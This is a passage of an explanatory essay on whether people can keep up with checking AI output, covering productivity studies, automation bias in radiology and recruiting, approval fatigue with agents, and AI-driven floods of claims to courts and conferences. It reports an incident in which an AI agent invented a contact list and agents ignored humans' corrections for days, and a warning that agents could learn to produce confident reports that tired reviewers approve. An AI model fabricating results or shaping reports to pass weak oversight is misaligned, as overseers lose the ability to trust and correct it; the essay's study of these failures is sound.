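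The researchers also set a complex management task, which they chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with AI were 19% less likely to get it right than those without. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* gives the drop as 19 percentage points, which is larger. For example, if 80% of consultants were right without AI, a 19% drop would leave about 65%, while a 19-point drop would leave 61%.

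The "jagged frontier" in the title is the uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do. Two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant may lie on opposite sides of it. The consultants in this experiment relied too much on the model even though they were experts working in their own field. Today's models are much better than GPT-4, so the particular task is now mainly of historical interest. But it may remain hard to tell where AI fails, because the mistakes of better models are rarer but not necessarily easier to recognise.

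Many people may also gain nothing even when the average improves. In *Experimenting with Generative AI* (2024), economics students analysed texts in Thai and did mathematics and data analysis in Stata, a statistics program. They were faster and scored higher on average with ChatGPT, but 42% did not improve on the mathematics and data analysis, and 34% did not improve on the texts. If an office shortened every analyst's deadline by the average time saved, many would have too little time and might skip checking their work, which is one of the easiest steps to cut.

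### Whole projects without a person

In all of these experiments, a person using AI stayed in charge of the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to full automation. It gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

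No experiment from 2023 gives a good idea of what agents like these can do. The index measures success rather than speed, but a higher success rate greatly reduces the checking needed for each usable result. If a client inspects every attempt and keeps only the acceptable ones, finding one worth keeping takes 40 inspections on average at a success rate of 2.5%, and between two and three at 41.3%. The checking needed for each usable project has therefore fallen by about 94% in a little over a year, even if each inspection takes as long as before.

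The total amount of checking may still have risen. Few clients would use an agent that fails 39 times out of 40, so reviewers would have little of its work to check. An agent that succeeds two times in five is worth trying on many projects, but more than half of its work is still not good enough. Clients who give agents 20 times as many projects as before would have 20 times as many attempts to inspect.

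### Why the gains shrink across a job

Doing one task much faster can save only a small part of the working week. If an employee writes for eight hours of a 40-hour week and uses AI to cut the time spent on half of that writing by 40%, the employee saves 1.6 hours, or 4% of the week. If only half the staff use AI this way, the office saves 2%. Faster writing also does little to speed up a decision that must then wait a week for a committee.

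Real savings seem to be about this size. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* cites an estimate by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that Danish workers who use AI chatbots saved about 2.8% of their working hours, or roughly an hour a week. Humlum and Vestergaard have since extended that research.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combines a survey from late 2024 with official records of pay and hours. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces answered the survey. They worked in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect early, including office clerks, customer support specialists, journalists and accountants. The paper compares how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It finds no difference two years after the release, and rules out an average effect larger than 2% in either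 direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or reported large benefits.

AI may still have affected how much these people produced. The records cover hours and earnings, and someone who finishes a report early usually stays at work and does something else. The study also compares users with non-users, so it could miss a change that affected everyone equally. But it is strong evidence that AI had not noticeably shortened users' working hours by the end of 2024. It does not cover the effects of the much more capable agents of 2026.

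Employers influence how much workers use chatbots and how much time they save. Daily use was 7% among workers whose employers did not encourage chatbots, provide one or offer training, compared with 28% among those whose employers did all three. In the latter group, 19% of users said they saved more than an hour a day. A few people in such a workplace may therefore produce much more than before while average output hardly changes. Colleagues who review their work would notice the increase long before economists did.

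The Danish records also bear on the fear that AI is removing the junior jobs in which people learn to check work. Early-career employment in the exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark, as it has in the United States, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This weakens the evidence for Catalini, Hui and Wu's Missing Junior Loop, at least for the first two years, because the American figures they cite do not separate firms that adopted AI from those that did not.

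### Where the saved time goes

Workers spend little of the saved time resting. In the Danish survey, where people could give more than one answer, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. The extra time on the same task is relevant to oversight because it could mean more careful work or simply more of it.

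AI also gives some people more to do. Even where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users said that AI had added to their workload, through either more of their usual tasks or new ones. The effect is clearer among the software company's support workers, who handled more chats an hour and had more open at once. Neither study shows that the extra load was harmful, and fewer support workers quit after the company introduced the assistant. But a worker with several customers waiting has less time to consider whether a suggested reply is right.

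Some of the new work involves checking. Humlum and Vestergaard asked people to describe the tasks that AI had created for them. About 42% of these tasks involved generating content, and 35% involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new tasks because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

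These percentages show that some workplaces respond to AI by creating more oversight. They do not measure how much time that oversight took, because they count kinds of task rather than hours, and most users had no new tasks. Compliance tasks were especially common among workers whose employers had trained them to use chatbots.

The most detailed account of how much saved time goes on checking comes from a survey of scientists. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain as part of a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) notes that this average covers only those who reported a net saving, so the figure for all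 scientists is lower. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

Of the scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) quotes Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, as being surprised by "the sheer size of the verification tax". Most of these scientists still keep well over half of the time they save.

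Checking is slow when it requires an experiment, such as making a protein and testing it in living cells. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. And 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk.

We should expect a growing backlog when hypotheses become easier to produce but no easier to test. This is less alarming than a backlog of unchecked letters, because scientists can set an untested hypothesis aside without misleading anybody. The extra hypotheses also may not deserve testing. The survey did not examine their quality, and Codreanu could say only that many seemed worth considering. The harm would come if scientists began to publish ideas they had not tested, and the number of hypotheses in the queue cannot show whether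 they do.

Records of scientists' chatbot use offer a partial check on these self-reports. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked the chatbot to clarify, check or revise its output. They did so more often when the request needed more expertise, which suggests that they direct their attention sensibly. They may also have checked the output of the other requests, because a scientist can read an answer carefully or run code without sending another message.

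None of these studies shows that AI has reduced the time people spend on oversight. To show that, researchers would have to measure how long reviewers spend on each piece of work, and how many errors they miss, before and after AI is introduced. The evidence on hours suggests the opposite, since scientists and some Danish office workers report that they now have to do extra checking.

Oversight can still cover a smaller share of the work even when people spend more time on it. Suppose a laboratory used to test 10 of its 20 hypotheses a year and now tests 12 of 40. It tests more hypotheses, but the share has fallen from half to 30%. The growing backlogs in science fit this pattern. The studies only imply that the same is happening in offices, and the most direct evidence is that most people in the writing experiment spent 3.3 minutes or less on a text they had not written.

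## Whether the people who check AI output keep up

When a patent office promotes an examiner, it gives them less time for each application. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research finding that promoted examiners then search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less valid on average. Lack of time is a more likely explanation than incompetence, since offices don't usually promote people for incompetence. The examiners still review each application and reach a decision, but they put less work into it.

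In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described a more extreme case at Cigna, an American health insurer. Software flagged claims whose treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and company doctors signed off the rejections in batches. Over two months they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to open a patient's file. Cigna called ProPublica's report biased and incomplete. Volume was probably not the only cause, because an insurer saves money when it rejects claims and has little reason to slow its doctors down. The software was simple by today's standards, so human review can become a formality even without advanced AI.

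More time for each case would help the patent examiners. But reviewers with plenty of time also miss errors because their attention lapses, they trust the machine over their own judgement, or they have forgotten how to do the work.

### The irony of automation

Automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that plant designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator must also take over when the automatic control fails, which is when the job is most difficult. By then the operator is out of practice and has little feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel.

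Attention also limits how long people can monitor a system. Bainbridge cited experiments Mackworth published in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Reviewing letters is more engaging than watching a dial, since every draft needs a decision. But the two jobs become more alike as AI improves. If one draft in 100 contains a serious error and each check takes five minutes, an error comes up about once every eight hours of checking. If the rate is one in 1,000, an error comes up about once every two working weeks. As *Flow-by-Flow* points out, people check less when errors are rare, and miss a larger share of them.

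Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether people are less attentive when the AI helping them is better. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 CVs to pick out the applicants who were good at mathematics. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from an AI system that they knew was right about 75%, about 85% or nearly 100% of the time. Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 30 seconds on each CV and followed its advice 53% of the time. Those with the 85% system spent about 19 seconds, much the same as recruiters without AI, and followed its advice 74% of the time.

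Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI led to worse decisions, but the evidence is thin. Recruiters were right about 74% of the time with the 85%-accurate system and about 75% of the time with the 75%-accurate one, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was clearer on a ten-point score that also counted the recruiters' confidence, but its statistical significance was still borderline.

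A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better system would have been right 85% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than the recruiters who reviewed its advice. When those recruiters overruled it, they must have replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. People were less attentive when the AI was good, but in this task more attention would have helped little unless they had also become better at judging when to overrule it.

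### Automation bias

People can also examine a case and still let a wrong automated suggestion sway them, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

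When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%. The batch was only 50 images, so automation bias doesn't depend on a large backlog.

Error rates this high are unlikely in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the researchers simulated the AI. A real product that was wrong on 12 of 40 images would probably lose its users' trust quickly. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images unaided.

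Another mammography experiment suggests a partial explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers typically caught 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at those images less. They seem to have stopped searching early, which left them with less evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's suggestion.

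Experience sometimes fully protects people from being misled by AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. But the study was small, and AI did mislead very experienced radiologists in the mammography study, so an office can't assume that a senior reviewer won't be misled.

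A language model's explanation may sound right even when its conclusion is wrong. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one randomly chosen group. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted it, and those who had the flawed version scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI.

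Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A statistical classifier could barely tell them apart, which suggests that the doctors had not simply copied the chatbot. But nobody planted errors in this trial. We would also expect similar notes if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, in which case agreeing with it would do no harm.

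### Approval fatigue and oversight saturation

Approval fatigue sets in when a system asks for permission so often that people stop reading the requests. Many AI agents pause for the user's approval during a task, which makes this a routine problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents wear down the abilities people need to oversee them.

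Users of an AI agent have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, accurate and consistent with the plan. The information they need is in long records of the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools and its exchanges with other software. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who coped by trusting an agent to follow its plan and by assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but miss any error that the plan or the tests do not reveal.

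They also warn of a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve any report that looks confident and is easy to skim, training may make agents better at producing such reports. This is plausible, but they do not show that it has happened.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users assess the pages a search engine returns, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions, often partway through a long plan. The difference is real, but people could still learn which requests deserve attention. Mitchell and colleagues also rely heavily on users' own accounts of losing focus, which are weaker evidence than the mammography experiments.

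People who start approving AI output more quickly are not necessarily tired. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters using an AI system that was 75% accurate spent about 33 seconds on each CV in the first half of the main task and about 28 in the second half, without becoming less accurate. They may have learned where to look. But the whole task took about an hour, so the result may not hold for someone who approves an agent's actions all day.

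The more agents a person oversees, the less time they have for each request. If each agent asks for approval every five minutes, a person overseeing one agent has at most five minutes per request, and a person overseeing ten has at most 30 seconds, even if they do nothing else. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use the term "oversight saturation" for the condition in which agents produce more activity than people can review, and scrutiny gives way to automation bias, reflexive approval and eventually disengagement. The researchers warn that this can go on for a long time before any particular failure reveals it.

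Noticing an error may also not be enough to stop it. In a report for Australia's industry department, Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which four agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with a matching name, which the agents treated as proof that the list existed. People repeatedly told the agents that it did not exist, but they kept searching for it over four days, until somebody stepped in to end the search.

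### Loss of skill

Even a rested and suspicious reviewer needs to know what a good answer looks like. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced the technology and 22.4% of the time in the three months afterwards.

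The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. If AI caused the fall, even long-practised skills can weaken within months. Expertise declines much more slowly in Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, where it shrinks because trainees no longer acquire it.

The study cannot establish the cause, though. The patients before and after differed in some ways, and adjusting for the recorded differences may not have been enough. The study also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, so there is much less evidence for this mechanism than for automation bias.

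Even a real loss of skill may be worth accepting. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. Patients therefore usually benefit, and the lost skill matters when the AI is unavailable or wrong. That is also when a hospital would rely on its doctors to oversee the AI.

### What the law asks of overseers

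Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require companies to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene in the system's operation. They must also be able to interpret its output and disregard, override or reverse it. The article sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically meet these demands at every decision. Telling people about automation bias does not remove it either, since the doctors with 20 hours of training still showed it.

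After surveying 41 policies that required human oversight, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, concluded in 2022 that people generally cannot do what these policies ask. Green also argued that the policies make things worse, because they give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and reassure the public that somebody is correcting them. Human review gave similar false reassurance outside government at Cigna, where doctors' signatures made the software's rejections look like medical judgements.

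Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. This is a good test, and the education department could apply it while piloting its tool, by putting known errors into some drafts and counting how many the staff catch at the pace it expects of them. If they catch few, their approval is a poor reason to send the letters.

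### Designs that improve review

Better design can help people check AI output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors assessed six fictitious cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. About half the doctors, chosen at random, also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each piece of advice. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other doctors, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

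The traffic light showed doctors where to focus, so they did not have to distrust everything equally. But three other language models produced its rating, so the design relies on AI to judge AI output. Half the cases also contained errors, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If errors were rarer and nearly every light were green, doctors might stop looking at the green cases.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers instead record their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they don't anchor on its suggestion. This should work especially well when the AI misses something, because the reviewer has to search the whole image first. But it also uses up most of the time that AI was supposed to save. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.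 Deciding first therefore suits a small number of important cases.

Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, which would free people to review those that are unusual, irreversible or likely to do serious harm. They would also cap each reviewer's load. If requests exceeded the cap, the organisation would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The reviewers' capacity would then set the pace, whereas now the agents usually do. The plan works only if someone can sort the cases correctly without first reviewing each one in full.

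For low-stakes work, an office can carefully read a sample. Suppose the education department's tool drafts 800 letters a month, and a faulty briefing document puts the wrong deadline into 40 of them. A random sample of 60 letters has about a 95% chance of including at least one bad letter, which would lead staff to the document and then to the other bad letters. If only one of the 800 letters were wrong, the same size sample would have less than an 8% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore good at finding repeated faults, but it offers little protection to a parent whose letter contains a one-off error.

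Planted errors can show whether reviewers are still paying attention. If staff catch 15 of 20 planted errors and also find 30 real ones, a reasonable estimate is that 10 of 40 real errors got through. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a system's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some errors are tests might reduce that problem, and reviewers could benefit from trusting the system a little less. Mitchell and colleagues point out the risk that employers will use the results to judge their staff's performance.

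Regular breaks and changes of task make sense because attention fades quickly, but rotation may not fully preserve skills. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift to maintain theirs. The Polish centres assigned examinations to AI or no AI at random according to the date, so their doctors kept getting unaided practice, but their unaided detection rate still fell. AI may not have caused that decline.

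### What a person can still check at volume

People can check large numbers of AI outputs when each comes with an independent source to compare it with, such as the briefing document for a deadline or the order for an invoice total. Reviewers can then catch errors without first sensing that something is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, so a link to the source should save reviewers time and help them resist wrong answers.

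Routine letters built from shared documents also suit human oversight, provided the office reads a proper sample and can correct letters it has already sent. Diagnoses, legal advice and long analyses are poorly suited to it, because checking them takes much of the expertise needed to produce them and a fluent draft can sway the reviewer. Specialists can still review such work well, but only as many cases as they have time to think through. A hospital can often keep up because its caseload limits how much its AI produces.

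An office that must accept whatever the public sends has no such limit. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if the reviewing load keeps growing by 30% a year and capacity does not otherwise increase, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years.

Nobody can think carefully about every step a busy group of AI agents takes before approving it. A person can decide in advance what the agents may do, approve the few actions that would be hard to undo, and keep the power to shut the agents down. The remaining steps need automatic limits or checks, and a person who clicks "approve" on all of them adds very little.

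## Whether courts, journals and public offices keep up

Courts and public offices have to deal with whatever people send them. Friction, the effort or cost of sending a letter, claim or paper, used to keep the amount manageable. Many offices depended on it without having planned to, but Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that states often make procedures difficult on purpose to ration demand.

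Suppose objecting to a tax bill takes six hours and people value their time at £10 an hour, so an objection costs them £60. One taxpayer has a 90% chance of getting back £50, worth £45 on average. Another has a 10% chance of getting back £400, worth £40 on average. Neither objects. If AI cuts the work to half an hour, the cost falls to £5 and both object. The longer process had deterred a weak claim, but also a small one that was very likely to be right. The tax office now has to read both to tell them apart.

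Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 kinds of writing where this may be happening, including cover letters, insurance claims, patent applications and letters to politicians, and grades the evidence for each. The list shows how many kinds of institution are exposed, but not how often they have problems, because it includes only examples that fit the pattern.

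### Public services

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) provide the broadest evidence on government in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They searched 12 countries, including Britain, the United States, Germany, Brazil and Japan, for services where AI had caused a surge in the number or complexity of requests. The search covered 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax, courts, public consultations and freedom of information.

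A language model with web access first suggested 2,288 services. A service stayed in the dataset only if AI could plausibly make applying easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or other reputable source attributed the change to AI. After human review, 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions remained. Legal services had the most cases (19), followed by complaints to regulators (10) and benefits (9).

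Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and half showed both changes. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about welfare benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 and attributed most of the increase to AI. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people tried to obtain disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. But most of the cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith. Although the title has the word "agentic" in it, 87% of the cases essentially involved a chatbot producing text with little effort, usually for a person who then submitted it by hand.

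Schmitz and colleagues cannot determine how much of the change AI caused, and they don't claim to. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly figures. They plot the figures from 2018 to 2025 for 12 services. Some of these surges began around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but others were already under way. The researchers included only surges that somebody had blamed on AI, so their dataset cannot be used to estimate what share of public services has a problem.

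They argue that any other explanation would have to assume that many officials in different countries had independently made the same mistake. But the mistakes might not be independent, because officials everywhere read the same news about AI, and it is more comfortable to blame a backlog on chatbots than on poor management. Officials also see the letters themselves, however, and economic hardship doesn't explain why a claimant would send 4,000 pages. AI has very probably made some requests longer, but its effect on their number is less certain.

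So far the damage is moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets, but no worse harm than earlier mass-comment campaigns had caused. The more serious cases involved court claims and objections to tax valuations, where successful applicants gain money or the law requires the office to process every submission. The problem could grow, since about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini concern dealings with government, which Freedman estimates is around 2 billion requests a year.

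### Cover letters and the loss of a signal

Friction also gave readers information. An employer who received a letter written for the job learned that the applicant had read the advertisement and cared enough to spend an hour on it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measured what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. The data included 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs. The site gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters, so the researchers could compare how their letters and other workers' letters changed over the same period.

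Workers with the tool wrote letters that matched the job more closely. According to Narayanan's summary, using AI raised a worker's chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, an increase of about half. But once the tool was available, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, so a tailored letter became a much weaker signal to employers. The drop was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers, who presumably noticed soonest that tailored letters had become easy to produce.

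Employers turned to applicants' work history instead, which spared them from reading every letter more carefully but probably put people with no history on the site at a disadvantage. A tribunal has no such substitute. A well-argued claim used to be a sign that the claimant or a lawyer had thought the case worth several hours of work. A judge who can no longer assume this must examine the claim itself, so an institution can need more review capacity even if the number of submissions stays the same.

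### Courts

Between 2005 and 2022, people without lawyers took part in about 23,210 civil cases a year in the US federal courts, excluding prisoners' cases. These made up around 11% of the total, a share that had been steady for two decades. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, report that the annual number of these cases then rose to 27,370 in the 2023 fiscal year, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025, when the share reached 16.8%. Almost all of the increase came from people bringing cases, while the number defending themselves without a lawyer fell slightly.

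Shah and Levy describe their evidence as suggestive because everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Still, the pattern fits AI well as an explanation. Filings without lawyers rose steeply in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is much of the work, and barely moved in areas such as patents, which need years of expert argument. All but six states exceeded their highest count from before AI. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds a similar pattern, except in Social Security appeals, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims and the share of people without one fell from 6.4% to 4.0%. People seem to handle their own cases mainly where they can't get affordable help from a person.

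Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. One is that people who fall behind on household debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer, but they would be counted as defendants, whose numbers fell. The retreat of federal enforcement in 2025 is a better explanation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or cut back 42 actions that year, leaving people to sue for themselves. This may account for part of the large jump in 2025, but it can't explain why the share had already reached 14.5% the year before.

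Filings by people without lawyers also rose around the Great Recession, before AI chatbots were in use. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* gives an increase of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, and Georgetown Law gives 42% for 2008 to 2012. Both figures are well below the recent increase, which took filings to 79% above their long-run average. AI probably caused much of the recent rise, but nobody has established how much.

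Attempts to detect AI in the documents leave the same uncertainty. Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year through a commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026, a sample that includes complaints by lawyers. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used a different method on civil rights and other statutory complaints by people without lawyers, and estimated that 13.9% of those not written on a standard form were AI-drafted. Yet the increase over the old average made up 44% of filings in 2025. These methods may miss many AI-drafted complaints, or many people may have asked a chatbot for advice and then written the complaint themselves. Otherwise, part of the rise has another cause.

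The federal courts appear to be keeping up on speed, but each case now involves more work. Cases without lawyers take as long as they did before AI, and the number that finish within six months has doubled, from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000. By mid-2025, these cases were producing 158% more docket entries (records of motions, responses, orders and similar steps) per court in their first six months than before AI, partly because there were more cases and partly because entries per case rose by 38%. Entries also rose by 23% in cases where everyone had a lawyer, so professionals may be using AI to write more too.

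Only Congress can add federal judges, and interim guidance forbids judges from using AI to draft opinions. If the same judges now finish twice as many of these cases, they or their staff must be working longer, spending less time on each case or taking time from other work. Shah and Levy did not measure how long judges spend on a case, so judges may be examining cases less closely even though the cases take as long as before to finish. Opposing parties also bear much of the extra cost. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports that, by one law firm's count, employment suits filed without lawyers rose by 49% in a year.

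Britain's employment tribunals are not keeping up. Claims rose by 39% in the year to March 2026, and the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. The backlog had reached a record 70,000 by the end of June (Young, 2026, *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims*). Some hearings are now scheduled for 2029.

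It is unclear how far AI is responsible. Judges say that it makes claims more numerous and complicated, but EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) notes that they call their evidence anecdotal. New claims in the latest quarter were up 28% on a year earlier, while the number of claims the tribunals closed fell by 6%. More complicated claims might explain some of that fall, but so might a shortage of judges, and a tribunal that closes fewer cases each year would build up a backlog even without AI.

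### A conference with twice as many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the past two years. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665. The selection committee has 99 members. If each paper had three readers from the committee, each member's load would rise from about 24 papers to about 50.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. The resulting papers may be correct and valuable, but their authors may be unable to answer questions about them, and answering questions is much of the point of a conference. The committee also expects many more mediocre papers, because outsiders may not know how high its standards are and so won't hold back weak work as regular authors do.

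STOC's new rules limit each author to five papers and require authors to give their names and post their papers publicly. Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute video in which one of them appears on screen and explains the work. The *Author Video Instructions* treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

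The video restores some of the effort that submitting a paper used to take, and it puts that effort on the author. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) describes a principle from computer network design, that a system is open to attack when making a request takes less effort than answering it. Recording a talk takes an author hours, while a reviewer can often tell within minutes whether the speaker understands the proof. The recording is light work for people who did the research themselves, but much harder for someone who would have to learn the subject first.

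It is too early to say whether the rules have worked. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules, and received slightly over 1,600. A limit of five papers per person does little to stop thousands of people from sending one each. The committee will announce its decisions in February 2027, and no one will know how good the talks are until June.

Submissions have also grown at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where they tripled in a year to 60,000 despite a new limit of 20 papers per author and one for anybody new to the field's main conferences. *Flooded Zones Part 1* cites research by Gartenberg and colleagues, who found that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release and that papers that used AI heavily tended to be less readable. The journal's reviewers therefore have more papers to review,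 and many of those papers take longer to read.

### When a rise in claims is justice

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, point out that rich and powerful people have always been able to hire someone to write for them. AI now gives similar help to a scientist who writes in a second language, a job seeker or a citizen with a complaint. Schneier and Sanders think this is good, but they object when people use AI to deceive, as when a lobbyist sends hundreds of letters in the names of invented citizens, which can drown out everyone else.

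This is a good test of whether a sender has done anything wrong, but it doesn't help an office cope, because 10,000 honest objections take at least as long to read as 10,000 fake ones. Schneier and Sanders accept that recipients cannot deal with the volume.

A rise in claims serves justice to the extent that the new claimants were entitled to something they had given up on getting. It is a failure if the office can no longer give claims a proper hearing. Both can happen at once, as in the federal courts. Among cases without lawyers that end within six months, settlements have risen from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals by a judge from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. That is roughly five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements.

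These figures are a rough guide to merit, because some defendants settle weak claims to avoid legal bills and judges dismiss some good claims over technical mistakes. Still, the mix of outcomes has hardly changed, which suggests that AI has not brought in a mass of worse claims. There is also little evidence in them that AI makes people better litigants. Outright wins remain below 1%, and Cohen-Sasson warns that a complaint can look like a lawyer's work without being any more effective.

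Georgetown Law objects to calling these litigants a burden, since many had no other way to get to court. That is a fair point about blame, but judges still have no more time to hear their cases. Delay often hurts other claimants most. A worker who was unfairly dismissed and gets a hearing in 2029 may by then have lost witnesses, savings and any realistic chance of returning to the job.

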